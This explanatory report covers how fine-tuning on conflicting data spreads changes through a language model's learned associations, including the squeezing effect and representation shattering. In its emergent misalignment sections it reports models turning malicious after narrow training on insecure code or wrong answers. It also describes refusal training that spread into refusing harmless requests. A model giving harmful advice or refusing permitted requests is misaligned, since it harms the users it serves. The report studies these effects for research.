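# How fine-tuning on conflicting data distorts a language model's learned associations, and whether misalignment is one switch or a diffuse effect

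## Learned associations and what it means for new data to conflict with them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then usually train it further on a much smaller dataset (fine-tuning) to give it a skill, a manner or newer information. Fine-tuning often changes a model's behavior beyond what the data covers. For example, a model that learns a false answer to one question may start to answer other questions differently. Since 2025, researchers have also found that fine-tuning a model on bad answers about one subject can worsen its conduct on other subjects. They call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with what the developers intend, as when a model advises a user to harm someone.

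Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network in such cases. Narrow training may shift one internal variable that many kinds of bad behavior depend on, or it may make many small, partly independent changes whose effects happen to appear together. Resolving the disagreement requires understanding how a model stores what it has learned, and therefore how it produces a single word.

### From a context to a probability

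A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the transformer, the standard design, each token of the context enters as a vector (a list of numbers). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows as a running sum. The vector passes up through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer l as

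hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward block transforms the information already at the current position.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

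pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In this report, an "association" is a learned tendency to give certain tokens high probability in a certain context. For example, suppose the context is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, Paris, Lyon and Nice, with logits of 10, 6 and 4. Softmax then gives Paris 98.0%, Lyon 1.8% and Nice 0.2%. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them.

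At each position in a training text, the cross-entropy loss is −log p(target), where p(target) is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. In the example, the loss is 0.02 if the text continues with Paris and 4.02 if it continues with Lyon. Training changes every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which raises the probability of the target. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the total probability of the other tokens falls by the same amount. To make Lyon more likely than Paris, training has to close the gap of 4 between these losses that pretraining created.

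### Why associations are not stored separately

This procedure does not assign each fact its own weights. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) points out that any weight could be used to store any piece of knowledge. In a feed-forward block, for example, each neuron has a "key", a pattern that the block compares with the incoming vector, and a "value", a vector that the block adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match. The block's contribution on the capital of France is a sum over many neurons, and the same neurons contribute to the sums for other facts.

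Researchers commonly describe the contents of the residual stream in terms of directions. A direction is a fixed vector in the stream. Researchers can measure how far the current activations (the numbers in the stream for a given input) point along it, subtract that component, or add more of it. One way to find a direction is to take the difference between two averages. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, averaged the activations over misaligned answers to 50 prompts and over aligned answers to the same prompts, then subtracted one average from the other. They warn that the result may also reflect differences in content or style between the two sets of answers.

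A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, and networks appear to represent many more properties than that. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the theory of this crowding, which goes by the name of superposition. In the basic model the hidden vector is a weighted sum,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … ,

where each f is the value of a feature ("is written in French", say) and each w is its direction. Suppose the directions have length one. Measuring along w₁ then returns f₁ plus f₂ times the overlap between w₁ and w₂, and so on for every other active feature. With an overlap of 0.1 and a second feature at strength 3, the reading for the first is off by 0.3. Networks can tolerate this because few features are active at once. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) builds a model of factual recall on the same idea, in which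 a fact comes out correctly when its own signal exceeds the interference from the rest.

Overlap matters for changing a fact as well as for reading one. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, treat a feed-forward matrix as a store of key–value pairs and work out what happens to an old fact j when someone writes a new value for fact e. The stored value for j moves by

p(e, j) × (new value of e − old value of e),

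where p measures the overlap of the two keys, after a rescaling that evens out the variance among keys. It is 0 for perpendicular keys and 1 for identical ones. When Hu and colleagues computed p for every pair among 128 facts in eleven models, most values lay close to zero, more tightly so in larger models, but no layer of any model was free of overlap.

Some pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of four models, p exceeded 0.95 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian, and an edit there that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's to French. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues more generally that overlap between directions tends to follow meaning. If so, side effects should have a pattern. The formula of Hu and colleagues describes a one-step edit to a single matrix. Ordinary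 fine-tuning changes many matrices over many steps, so the formula helps identify which facts are exposed but is a poor guide to how much they will change.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common alternative that needs fewer computing resources, freezes each original matrix W and learns a small addition to it. The layer then uses W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 32, the addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 4.2 million in the original. Haseeb and Tahir used a rank of 32 to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters. They computed the loss only over the assistant's replies, so the model was not trained to predict the users' questions.

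The addition BA acts on every context that passes through the layer, whatever the fine-tuning data was about, so it can alter old associations even though the original weights are frozen. Either method can therefore produce collateral change, meaning a change in the model's answer to a question that the fine-tuning data did not address.

### Familiar, novel and conflicting data

The amount of collateral change may depend on how the new data relates to what the model has already learned. Clemente and colleagues sort facts into three classes. "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" is familiar to a model that already gives that answer. "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan" is novel because the person and the language are invented, so the model has no settled answer. "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English" would be conflicting (they call it "dissonant") because the model has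 learned another answer and so assigns "English" a low probability.

Loss alone doesn't distinguish novel data from conflicting data, because the target can be improbable in both cases. For Myrthil, the model may spread the remaining probability over many languages, while for Darrieux it puts nearly all of it on French. Clemente and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use a pretrained GPT-2's activations and gradients to identify whether a fact was novel, familiar or conflicting with 94.7% accuracy, compared with one third for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from the invented names, which are unusual strings, but names can't explain how the classifier distinguished familiar facts from conflicting ones.

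Novel data can also damage what a model has learned. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new individuals wiped out much of a model's earlier knowledge within the first few hundred steps, whereas further training on part of the original data did not. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes a precaution against such forgetting, used when teaching models an invented verb, "blorked". An extra term in the loss penalised any departure from the original model's probabilities. To attribute damage to conflict, an experimenter therefore has to show that the same amount of novel data does less damage.

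Whether new data conflicts with a model's learned associations depends on what that model has learned, not directly on whether the data is true. A correct report of a new head of state conflicts with what an older model has learned, while a false claim about an unknown person is new to the model but does not conflict. Conflict also comes in degrees. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers into five levels of wrongness. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how much probability the model gave to an answer at each level compared with the correct answer.

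Data can conflict with a fact, as "The capital of France is Lyon" does, or, in a looser sense, with a norm. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests, each followed by insecure code that was not labelled as insecure. This data contradicts the trained assistant's general tendency to give answers that serve the user, although sloppy code is common on the web and no single line of it need be improbable. The strength of that tendency can't be read from the probability of one token, like Paris. Clemente and colleagues leave open whether updates to a model's learned values behave like updates to its facts.

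### One switch or scattered changes

Researchers measure misalignment as the percentage of a model's answers that are misaligned. They sample many answers to a set of questions, and a second model, the judge, scores each one. Haseeb and Tahir, for instance, count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. The percentage depends heavily on the choice of questions.

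On the single-switch account, narrow training shifts one internal variable that misaligned behaviours share. On the diffuse account, these behaviours result from many partly independent changes across the network. Descriptions this loose could fit almost any result, but the two accounts predict different results on four tests.

| Test | Single-switch account | Diffuse account |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models fine-tuned on different bad datasets | All have moved along the same direction | Each has moved along directions of its own |
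| Remove the direction from a misaligned model | Misalignment disappears on all subjects | Most of it remains |
| Add the direction to an ordinary model | Broad misalignment appears | At most a few behaviours change |
| Track several misaligned behaviours | They rise together | They rise separately |

Published work disagrees on whether a shared variable controls misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known case for one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of misalignment, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes that the direction from one dataset carries over to another.

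All of the tests have confounds. Because directions overlap, removing one also removes part of nearby directions, and misalignment could fall simply because the model is damaged. In a convincing removal experiment, researchers therefore check that the answers stay coherent and that removing a random direction doesn't reduce misalignment too. Adding a direction has a similar problem, since adding a large enough amount of almost any direction will disrupt a model somehow.

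The word "switch" also implies that training changed the model in one place, a claim that needs separate evidence. The residual stream is a sum, so weight changes in dozens of places can add up to movement along a single direction. Two models might share that direction even though different attention heads write to it, which is why Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared heads separately. A shared direction is therefore good evidence that the effects of the changes converge somewhere, but weaker evidence that training made the changes in one place.

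The other claim is that misalignment is all-or-nothing. Owain Evans, whose organisation Truthful AI ran the insecure-code experiment, told Quanta Magazine that the same model sometimes answers nicely and sometimes maliciously. On one selection of questions, 20% of the answers were malicious. That figure is equally consistent with a switch that turns fully on in one answer out of five and with a slight shift in every answer that pushes one in five past the judge's threshold. Measuring activations along the direction for each answer could distinguish these cases, because a switch should produce two clusters and a graded shift should produce one broad spread.

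Misalignment varies by degree more clearly between models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that misalignment depends on the fraction of incorrect answers in the training data, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that it increases with how wrong those answers are. Neither result counts against a single shared variable, since one variable can take a range of values.

### Damaged recall and bad conduct

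Conflicting data can worsen both a model's recall of facts and its conduct, but results from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that conduct can get much worse while knowledge stays largely intact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on increasingly wrong mathematics answers, and the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, barely changed. When the fine-tuned model wrote its own answers, it gave wrong ones like those in its training data, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned more probability to the true answers.

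MMLU is a coarse measure, though, and a model could lose many particular facts without much change in its score. The strongest evidence of lost facts comes from Clemente and colleagues, who tested only recall, in GPT-2 and GPT-J. These older models had no assistant training, so they had no norms from it that could erode. Representation shattering, in which editing a small model breaks up its orderly internal arrangement of facts, also concerns recall and is not by itself a reason to expect malicious advice.

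## Why one contradictory example changes other predictions

A single training step on "The capital of France is Lyon" moves the weights that produced the model's old answer, and most of those weights help to produce other answers too. The formula of Hu and colleagues gives the side effects of a deliberate edit to one matrix. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a counterpart for an ordinary gradient step on a whole network. If the model trains on prompt x with target answer y, its log-probabilities for the next token on another prompt x' change by approximately

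Δ log p(x') ≈ −η · A(x') · K(x', x) · G(x, y)

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

### The three factors

G is the gap between the model's prediction on x and the target. For cross-entropy loss, it is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector that has 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. Because of the minus sign in the formula, a positive entry in G lowers the corresponding token's logit and a negative entry raises it.

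K measures how much the logit gradients on the two prompts overlap. The gradient of a logit lists how much that logit would change if each weight changed slightly. K contains the inner product of every logit's gradient on x' with every logit's gradient on x. It is large when the logits on both prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they depend on separate weights. Only trainable weights count, so K differs between LoRA and full fine-tuning. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, K has 2.5 billion entries, and researchers usually summarise it by its overall magnitude.

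The term A converts logit changes into log-probability changes. It subtracts the average logit change on x', weighted by the model's current probabilities for x', because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The derivation applies the chain rule in stages. The training step moves the weights by −η times the logit gradients on x, weighted by G. Multiplying that movement by the logit gradients on x' gives the logit changes there, −ηKG, and A converts these into changes in log-probability. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, shows that the error is of order η², so it shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller. For an answer of several tokens, the formula adds up one such term per token, with the earlier tokens of the training answer included in the context.

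### Training on Lyon

Suppose the model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris, Lyon and Rome at probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Training on Lyon gives G = (0.90, −0.94, 0.04), which has length 1.30. Training on Paris, already the most likely completion, gives a vector of length 0.12.

Suppose the model gives Paris 0.85, Lyon 0.05 and Rome 0.10 on a related prompt, such as "The French government sits in". For simplicity, let ηK be 0.5 times the identity matrix, so that each logit on one prompt affects only the same logit on the other. The table shows how one step changes the probabilities on the related prompt. The novel example is about an invented country, so the model starts with a probability of one third on each city.

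| Training example | G (Paris, Lyon, Rome) | Length of G | Related prompt after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting: France, Lyon | (0.90, −0.94, 0.04) | 1.30 | 0.75, 0.11, 0.14 |
| Familiar: France, Paris | (−0.10, 0.06, 0.04) | 0.12 | 0.86, 0.05, 0.09 |
| Novel: invented country, Lyon | (0.33, −0.67, 0.33) | 0.82 | 0.82, 0.08, 0.10 |

The conflicting step doubles Lyon's probability on a prompt that was not in the training data. It also raises Rome's probability from 0.10 to 0.14, although no example favoured Rome. Rome's probability rises even though its logit falls by 0.02, because the logit of Paris falls by 0.45. Paris holds most of the probability, so the weighted average logit change is −0.36, and Rome gains 0.34 relative to that average. The novel step does not raise Rome's probability in this way, because it lowers the logits of Paris and Rome equally.

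So weakening an established answer can make any of the alternatives more likely, including ones that have nothing to do with the new data. The same thing happens on the training prompt itself, where a step of this size would raise the probability of Rome from 0.04 to about 0.055. This increase follows from Ren and Sutherland's own equations for the start of training on conflicting data, although they describe supervised fine-tuning as pushing down every answer except the target. Their description is right once the target has become likely.

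Conflicting and novel examples differ much more in the direction of G than in its length. The length can't exceed √2, or about 1.41, however confident the model was in the old answer, and it is already close to 1 for a novel fact with the probability spread evenly over a vocabulary of realistic size. A conflicting example therefore pushes at most about 1.4 times as hard per step as a novel one. The direction differs because nearly all of the conflicting example's downward push falls on one answer that other prompts also rely on. Conflicting data may also need more steps, since Paris starts with a logit lead of 2.7 over Lyon, while the invented country's three options start level.

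The example holds K fixed, but K may be smaller for novel data, because a prompt about an invented country may share fewer gradients with prompts about France than another prompt about France does. That would be a second reason for novel data to damage other predictions less. By the same logic, an unlikely keyword should spread more readily into unrelated contexts (priming) than a likely one.

### Whether shared gradients predict the spread

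Ren and Sutherland first illustrated the formula on a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of "4" on images of 9, which look similar, and hardly changed the predictions on images of 0. These small effects accumulated over training, so on images of 4 the network gave more probability to "9" than to other wrong digits.

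For language models, they used a less direct test. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with human-preferred answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of several other answers to 500 of those prompts. Rephrasings of the trained answer and answers that human raters had rejected became more likely at first and then less likely. Shuffled versions of the trained answer, which are not grammatical English, became less likely from the start.

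In Ren and Sutherland's explanation, answers that resemble the target become more likely along with it because they share gradients with it. As the target becomes likely, G shrinks and this effect fades, but the other answers keep being pushed down because probabilities must sum to one. The curves fit this explanation, but Ren and Sutherland did not measure K. They inferred which answers have a large K from their resemblance to the target.

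Throughout training, the model became steadily more likely to answer question A with the answer it was trained to give to question B. Ren hypothesizes that some hallucinations begin this way, when a model reuses a phrase that was right in one context in another where it is wrong. All the training answers in this experiment were good, so fine-tuning can distort a model's other predictions even without bad data.

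In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured K for a change in behavior rather than a change in a fact. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The models learned to refuse harmful requests, but they also began to refuse more than 20% of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". In the smallest model, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% even for a question about how hurricanes form.

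Throughout this training, K between the harmful requests and the harmless but harmful-sounding ones stayed high. Lu and colleagues then tried training the models, before teaching refusals, to represent the two kinds of request differently at a middle layer, which should reduce K between them. Models that went through this extra stage refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because refusals spread less when the researchers acted on the supposed cause. However, they computed K approximately and only for the first token of the answer, and one of their five tests of excessive refusal used the benchmark that supplied the harmless prompts for the extra stage.

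### The squeezing effect

Some methods also train a model to avoid an unwanted answer by taking a step that increases the loss on it, which reverses the sign of η. Suppose such a step, with the same size as before, is used to lower the probability of Lyon after "The capital of France is". Lyon falls from 0.06 to 0.025, and Paris rises from 0.90 to 0.947. But Rome also falls, from 0.04 to 0.027, although the data contained no evidence against Rome.

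Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down an answer that is already unlikely moves probability mostly to the model's top answer, and some of that probability comes from the other answers. In G, the entry for Paris is 0.90, so the reversed step raises the logit of Paris almost as much as it lowers that of Lyon. Because Paris already dominates the softmax sum, this increase shrinks every other answer's share.

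They proved two parts of this for a softmax classifier in which only the final layer is trained. The probability of the unwanted answer always falls, and that of the most likely remaining answer always rises. How the other probabilities change depends on the starting distribution. In a simulation with 50 classes, they first pushed down one class while all 50 were about equally likely, and the lost probability spread evenly over the others. They then used a distribution with a few likely classes. Pushing down the most likely class raised the probabilities of the other likely ones. Pushing down a class with a probability of roughly 0.00001 raised only the top class's probability, and even the next most likely classes became much less likely.

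Ren identifies three uses of such steps in language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In machine unlearning, developers try to make a model forget something. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, compares a group of sampled answers and penalises the worse ones.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such step. It pushes the target up and the other answers down in proportion to their current probability, so most of the decrease falls on the old top answer. On conflicting data this initially flattens the distribution, whereas squeezing sharpens it. The squeezing effect therefore doesn't explain well what happens after supervised fine-tuning on false facts or insecure code. It matters more for models that developers have trained against bad answers, where it could reinforce whatever the model already tended to produce.

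The effect appears in real models. Ren and Sutherland found that every answer they tracked eventually became less likely during DPO, including the preferred ones. The lost probability went to the model's top choice at each position. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), the log-probability of the sequence of those top choices rose from −113 to −63, faster than the log-probability of the training answers had risen during supervised fine-tuning. Such a sequence is not necessarily a good answer, or even grammatical.

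They also tested a remedy. If squeezing is worst for unlikely answers, making the rejected answers more likely before DPO should weaken it, so they added those answers to the supervised stage. This made the model slightly worse at first, but after four epochs of DPO, GPT-3.5 rated its answers above those of a model trained with the standard procedure in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 60%. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same problem in models that process images and text, again for rejected answers that already had low probability under the model.

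The theory has a gap here, because DPO always pairs a push down with a push up, and Ren acknowledges that the squeezing effect cancels out when both apply to the same context. He argues that the effect survives because the contexts soon differ. If one answer begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", they share a context only up to the first word, and the pushes can't cancel after that. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, upward pushes alone flattened the predictions and paired pushes made them more peaked, which is consistent with his argument. The argument is therefore plausible for long answers, but not proven.

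### Overlapping features as a route for the spread

K is defined by gradients, but it simplifies if training changes only the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits. K is then the identity matrix multiplied by the inner product of the two prompts' final vectors, h(x') · h(x). The Lyon example uses this simplification. Training on one prompt affects the other to the extent that their final vectors point the same way.

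Under superposition, each of those vectors is a weighted sum of feature directions, so the inner product can come from active features the prompts share, from different active features whose directions overlap, or from both. Suppose x activates only feature 1, with strength 3, and x' activates only feature 2, with strength 2. If the directions have length one and an overlap of 0.1, the inner product is 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. If both prompts had activated the same feature at those strengths, it would be 6. Training on x therefore affects x' a tenth as much as it would if they shared a feature. If the overlap were negative, training on x would push x' the opposite way.

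When training also changes earlier layers, it can strengthen a feature as well as change how later layers use it. This also strengthens overlapping features, in proportion to the overlap. Emergent misalignment could in principle arise this way. If the feature for insecure code overlaps with features for deception or harmful advice, strengthening it would also partly strengthen them. A researcher could test this by measuring the overlaps before fine-tuning and checking whether they predict which behaviors change. If the overlaps were measured only afterwards, the researcher could mistake an overlap produced by the training for a cause of the changed behavior.

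Whether the side effects follow a pattern depends on why features overlap. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* notes that amplifying or suppressing one feature often has unintended effects on others, which researchers have mostly blamed on chance overlaps between unrelated features. Chance overlaps would scatter the side effects. If overlap instead follows meaning, as the paper argues, strengthening one harmful feature would mainly affect related harmful features, and the result could look like a general change of character.

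Systematic overlap also makes it harder to distinguish the single-switch account from the diffuse one. For example, a model might have ten harmful features, each with its own direction and an overlap of 0.3 with each of the others. Strengthening one by 1.0 would raise the other nine by 0.3 each. If a researcher then subtracted the average of the ten directions from this change, the trained feature would keep 0.63 of its increase, while the other nine would end up slightly below where they started, at −0.07. This would remove the broad misalignment and leave most of the narrow kind, which would look like the effect of turning off a switch even though the model has ten separate features. One could reply that ten directions with equal overlaps do have a common component and that this component is the switch, in which case the disagreement would be partly about terminology.

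### From one step to a whole training run

The formula describes one small step from the model's current state. The step in the Lyon example is large enough that the formula gives probabilities of 0.78, 0.11 and 0.14 on the related prompt, which add up to 1.03. The probabilities in the table add up to 1 because they are recomputed from the new logits with a softmax. Real steps are usually much smaller, but there are many of them, and A, K and G all change during training.

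G shrinks predictably as the model learns the target, but K is harder to predict. In the digit network, Ren found that K's overall size changed a lot during training, while the ranking of which digits affected which stayed fairly stable after a disorderly start. Lu and colleagues found K stable during refusal training. These results may not hold for a long run on heavily conflicting data, which may reorganise the features that K depends on. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers commonly use optimizers such as Adam, which carry over momentum from earlier steps and rescale the step for each weight. Ren's experiments only covered models of up to about three billion parameters.

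The combined effect of many examples may matter more than any single step, because their effects on a given prompt roughly add up. Suppose each of 6,000 examples of insecure code pushes a shared feature one unit in the same direction, and also pushes an unrelated answer one unit in a random direction. After one pass, the shared feature has moved 6,000 units, while the random pushes have mostly cancelled, typically leaving a shift of about 77 units (the square root of 6,000). So even if most of a single example's effect on other predictions is scattered, the part that the examples have in common can dominate by the end. But if the examples have little in common beyond their subject, no broad effect builds up.

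According to the formula, training on x will affect x' whenever K is not zero, but a large K could mean either one coherent shift along a single direction or thousands of unrelated changes. To tell which occurred for a given dataset, researchers have to look at the activations, for instance by measuring whether the first optimizer step already moves them along a misalignment direction.

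## Edits to facts in small models trained from scratch

Nobody has a full list of what a large pretrained model has learned, so after changing one fact researchers can only check a sample of the others. With a small model trained on invented facts, they know the right answer to every question and how the facts fit together, so they can measure the damage exactly.

### A model that learned three rings

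In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 numbered entities. They arranged the entities in a circle in three random orders. In each order, eight relations link an entity to the ones that lie one to four places away, clockwise or anticlockwise. If one order runs 5, 900, 31, 77, then "two places clockwise from 5" is 31. This gives 24 relations and 49,152 facts. The training text consisted of random walks over these facts: an entity, a relation, the entity it leads to, another relation, and so on.

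They tested the model in three ways. Direct recall covers facts that appeared in training. Logical inference covers facts whose reverse appeared in training. For example, the training data may have stated that 900 is one place clockwise from 5, but never that 5 is one place anticlockwise from 900. Compositional inference chains two relations in a combination that was not in the training data. Before any edit, the model scored 94–99% on the first two tests and 79–94% on the third, depending on the order, so it had learned the circular arrangement as well as a list of facts.

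The arrangement was also visible inside the network. Nishi and colleagues held the relation fixed and used Isomap, a method that preserves distances along a curved surface, to project the second attention layer's outputs for many entities into three dimensions. The entities lay on a ring in their cyclic order for all 24 relations.

### How ROME changes one fact

To change a fact, Nishi and colleagues mainly used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats a feed-forward matrix W as a store of keys and values. ROME first computes a key k\* for the subject by averaging the subject's activations over many random contexts. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what else the model predicts about the subject. Finally, it replaces W with

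W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C records how the keys of ordinary text are distributed. The new matrix returns exactly v\* for the key k\*. For any other key k, its output moves by the same vector, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. That fraction is the overlap p from the formula of Hu and colleagues. Overlap is hard to avoid here, because the 2,048 entities share a residual stream with only 24 dimensions.

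Each of the three orders had a different role in an edit. The edit relations belonged to the order containing the changed fact, the retain relations supplied facts that the editing method tried to preserve, and the test relations served only to check for damage. Each order took each role in turn, and the model had learned all three in the same way.

The distance of an edit is the number of places between the old answer and the new one. If an edit replaces 900 with 31 as the neighbor of 5, and 31 is one place away from 900, the distance is 1.

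### The damage from a single edit

Nishi and colleagues made 25 counterfactual edits (ones that replace a correct answer with a false one) at each distance from 1 to 4. To measure the distortion, they computed the distance between the internal vectors of every pair of entities, before and after the edit, and collected these distances in two tables, D and D\*. Their measure is

R = ‖D\* − D‖ / ‖D‖

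where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is zero if no distance changes. The table gives the average change in direct recall, in percentage points.

| Edit distance | Recall, edit order | Recall, retain order | Recall, test order | R, test order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 1.84 |
| 2 | −67.0 | −66.7 | −67.0 | 21.89 |
| 3 | −77.1 | −75.5 | −76.1 | 26.52 |
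| 4 | −77.9 | −75.4 | −77.9 | 28.68 |

After one edit to a false fact at distance 4, the model could recall only about a fifth of what it had learned. Logical inference fell by almost the same amount, and compositional inference by slightly more. Nishi and colleagues call the breakdown of the rings "representation shattering" and propose that it explains why editing harms models.

The edit damaged the test order as much as the edited one. The orders are independent random arrangements, so a false claim about one implies nothing about another. The damage must therefore come from the entities and weights that the orders share inside the network. The edit shifts every output of the edited matrix along a single vector, so moving activations along one direction can wreck thousands of separate facts instead of producing one coherent new behavior.

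Nearly all of the damage appears between distances 1 and 2, so it looks more like a threshold than the growth with distance that Nishi and colleagues describe. A likely reason is that neighboring entities have similar representations, so a small adjustment is enough to change one answer to the next.

Corrective edits, which replace a wrong answer the model had learned with the right one, still lowered recall by about 22 points in every order and compositional inference by 30 to 32 points. These edits made the model's knowledge more consistent with the graph, so inconsistency can't be the whole cause. A correction still contradicts what the model has learned, and that seems to be enough to cause the drop.

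### How well distortion explains the damage

Across the corrective edits, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905). R tracks the damage less closely when different editing methods are compared. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, three successors to ROME, did somewhat less harm than ROME, with recall in the test order falling by 70, 66 and 53 points at distance 4. But R was only 7.7 for MEMIT at that distance, while it was 21.9 for ROME at distance 2, where the loss of recall was slightly smaller. With PMET, R hardly changed between distance 2 and distance 4 (6.1 and 6.3), but the loss of recall grew from 43 to 53 points. R is therefore useful for ranking edits made with one method, but it can't be converted directly into an amount of lost recall.

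In the published pictures of broken rings, an edited model's wrong answers can themselves make a ring look worse, because Nishi and colleagues chose which points to plot partly from the model's answers. They did this to make the pictures easier to read. R does not depend on this step.

They argue that choosing the edit distance comes close to intervening on the geometry, though they don't claim to have proved causation. An edit to a distant answer probably also needs a larger change to the weights, which could harm the rings and the answers separately. A more convincing experiment would repair the geometry and check whether the model's answers recover.

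### Months, cities and countries

The vectors for the days of the week and the months of the year also form rings in large language models. Nishi and colleagues show both rings in Llama 3.1 405B, but they edited only the months, and in smaller models. They used MEMIT to edit false answers into Llama 3 8B Instruct for prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of". The correct answer is September, and an edit at distance 2 changes it to July, two months away. They made 36 such edits at each distance from 1 to 3, in batches of four.

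The larger the distance, the more the ring of months broke up at layer 19 and the lower the model scored on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam. The decline was gradual, without the collapse seen in the small model after a single edit. The ring broke up in the same way in Mamba 2.8B, which is not a transformer. The researchers could not run the exam on Mamba because it has no instruction training.

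Many facts form trees rather than rings, since cities belong to countries and countries to continents. Nishi and colleagues used ROME to move 25 European cities to other countries in GPT-2 XL. They found no recognisable tree in the model's representations, even before the edits, but could still measure which countries lay close together. Moving Paris to the United Kingdom distorted the representations more than moving it to Spain, which was closer to France. Across all 25 cities, moving a city to the farthest country produced 15% more distortion than moving it to the nearest. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the effect is small compared with the twelvefold increase between distances 1 and 2 in the ring model, and they report no accompanying loss of accuracy.

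### Fine-tuning on new people

ROME writes its change in one step, so these experiments don't show what ordinary training would do. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. For each person, they kept five of the 25 sentence templates for each attribute for testing, so the model could not score well just by memorizing sentences. They then fine-tuned the model on people who weren't in the original training data.

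The model's recall of facts about the original people fell mostly in the first hundred or so steps, when it had learned almost nothing about the new people, though it did learn about them with longer training. Adding more new people made the early drop larger. In contrast, fine-tuning on people who had appeared rarely in the original data raised recall of facts about them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

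The new facts contradicted nothing in the original biographies, but before fine-tuning the model already gave confident wrong answers about people absent from its training data. Its loss on these people was higher than that of a model that predicted answers only from how common each one was. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning takes many steps to correct this overconfidence and damages old knowledge in the meantime. A fact about an unknown person can therefore be novel and still conflict, to some degree, with an answer the model would give, so novel and conflicting data are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

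Mixing old biographies into the new data, which researchers call replay, reduced the final loss of recall and helped restore lost facts, but it didn't prevent the initial drop. Later studies report better results. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that even 10% replay preserved a substantial amount of the original knowledge. In a toy experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model that trained on its own generated examples of old tasks forgot nothing. These results don't rule out a temporary early drop, which wouldn't show up in a measurement at the end of training.

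Zucchet and colleagues found that the model attended to much the same tokens before and after fine-tuning. They also reproduced the main results in a small network without attention, which suggests that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers, where the new facts corrupt key–value associations. Recall of the people the model had learned about before fine-tuning sometimes improved again later in training without any replay, but they did not explain why.

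### Hidden facts and eroded facts

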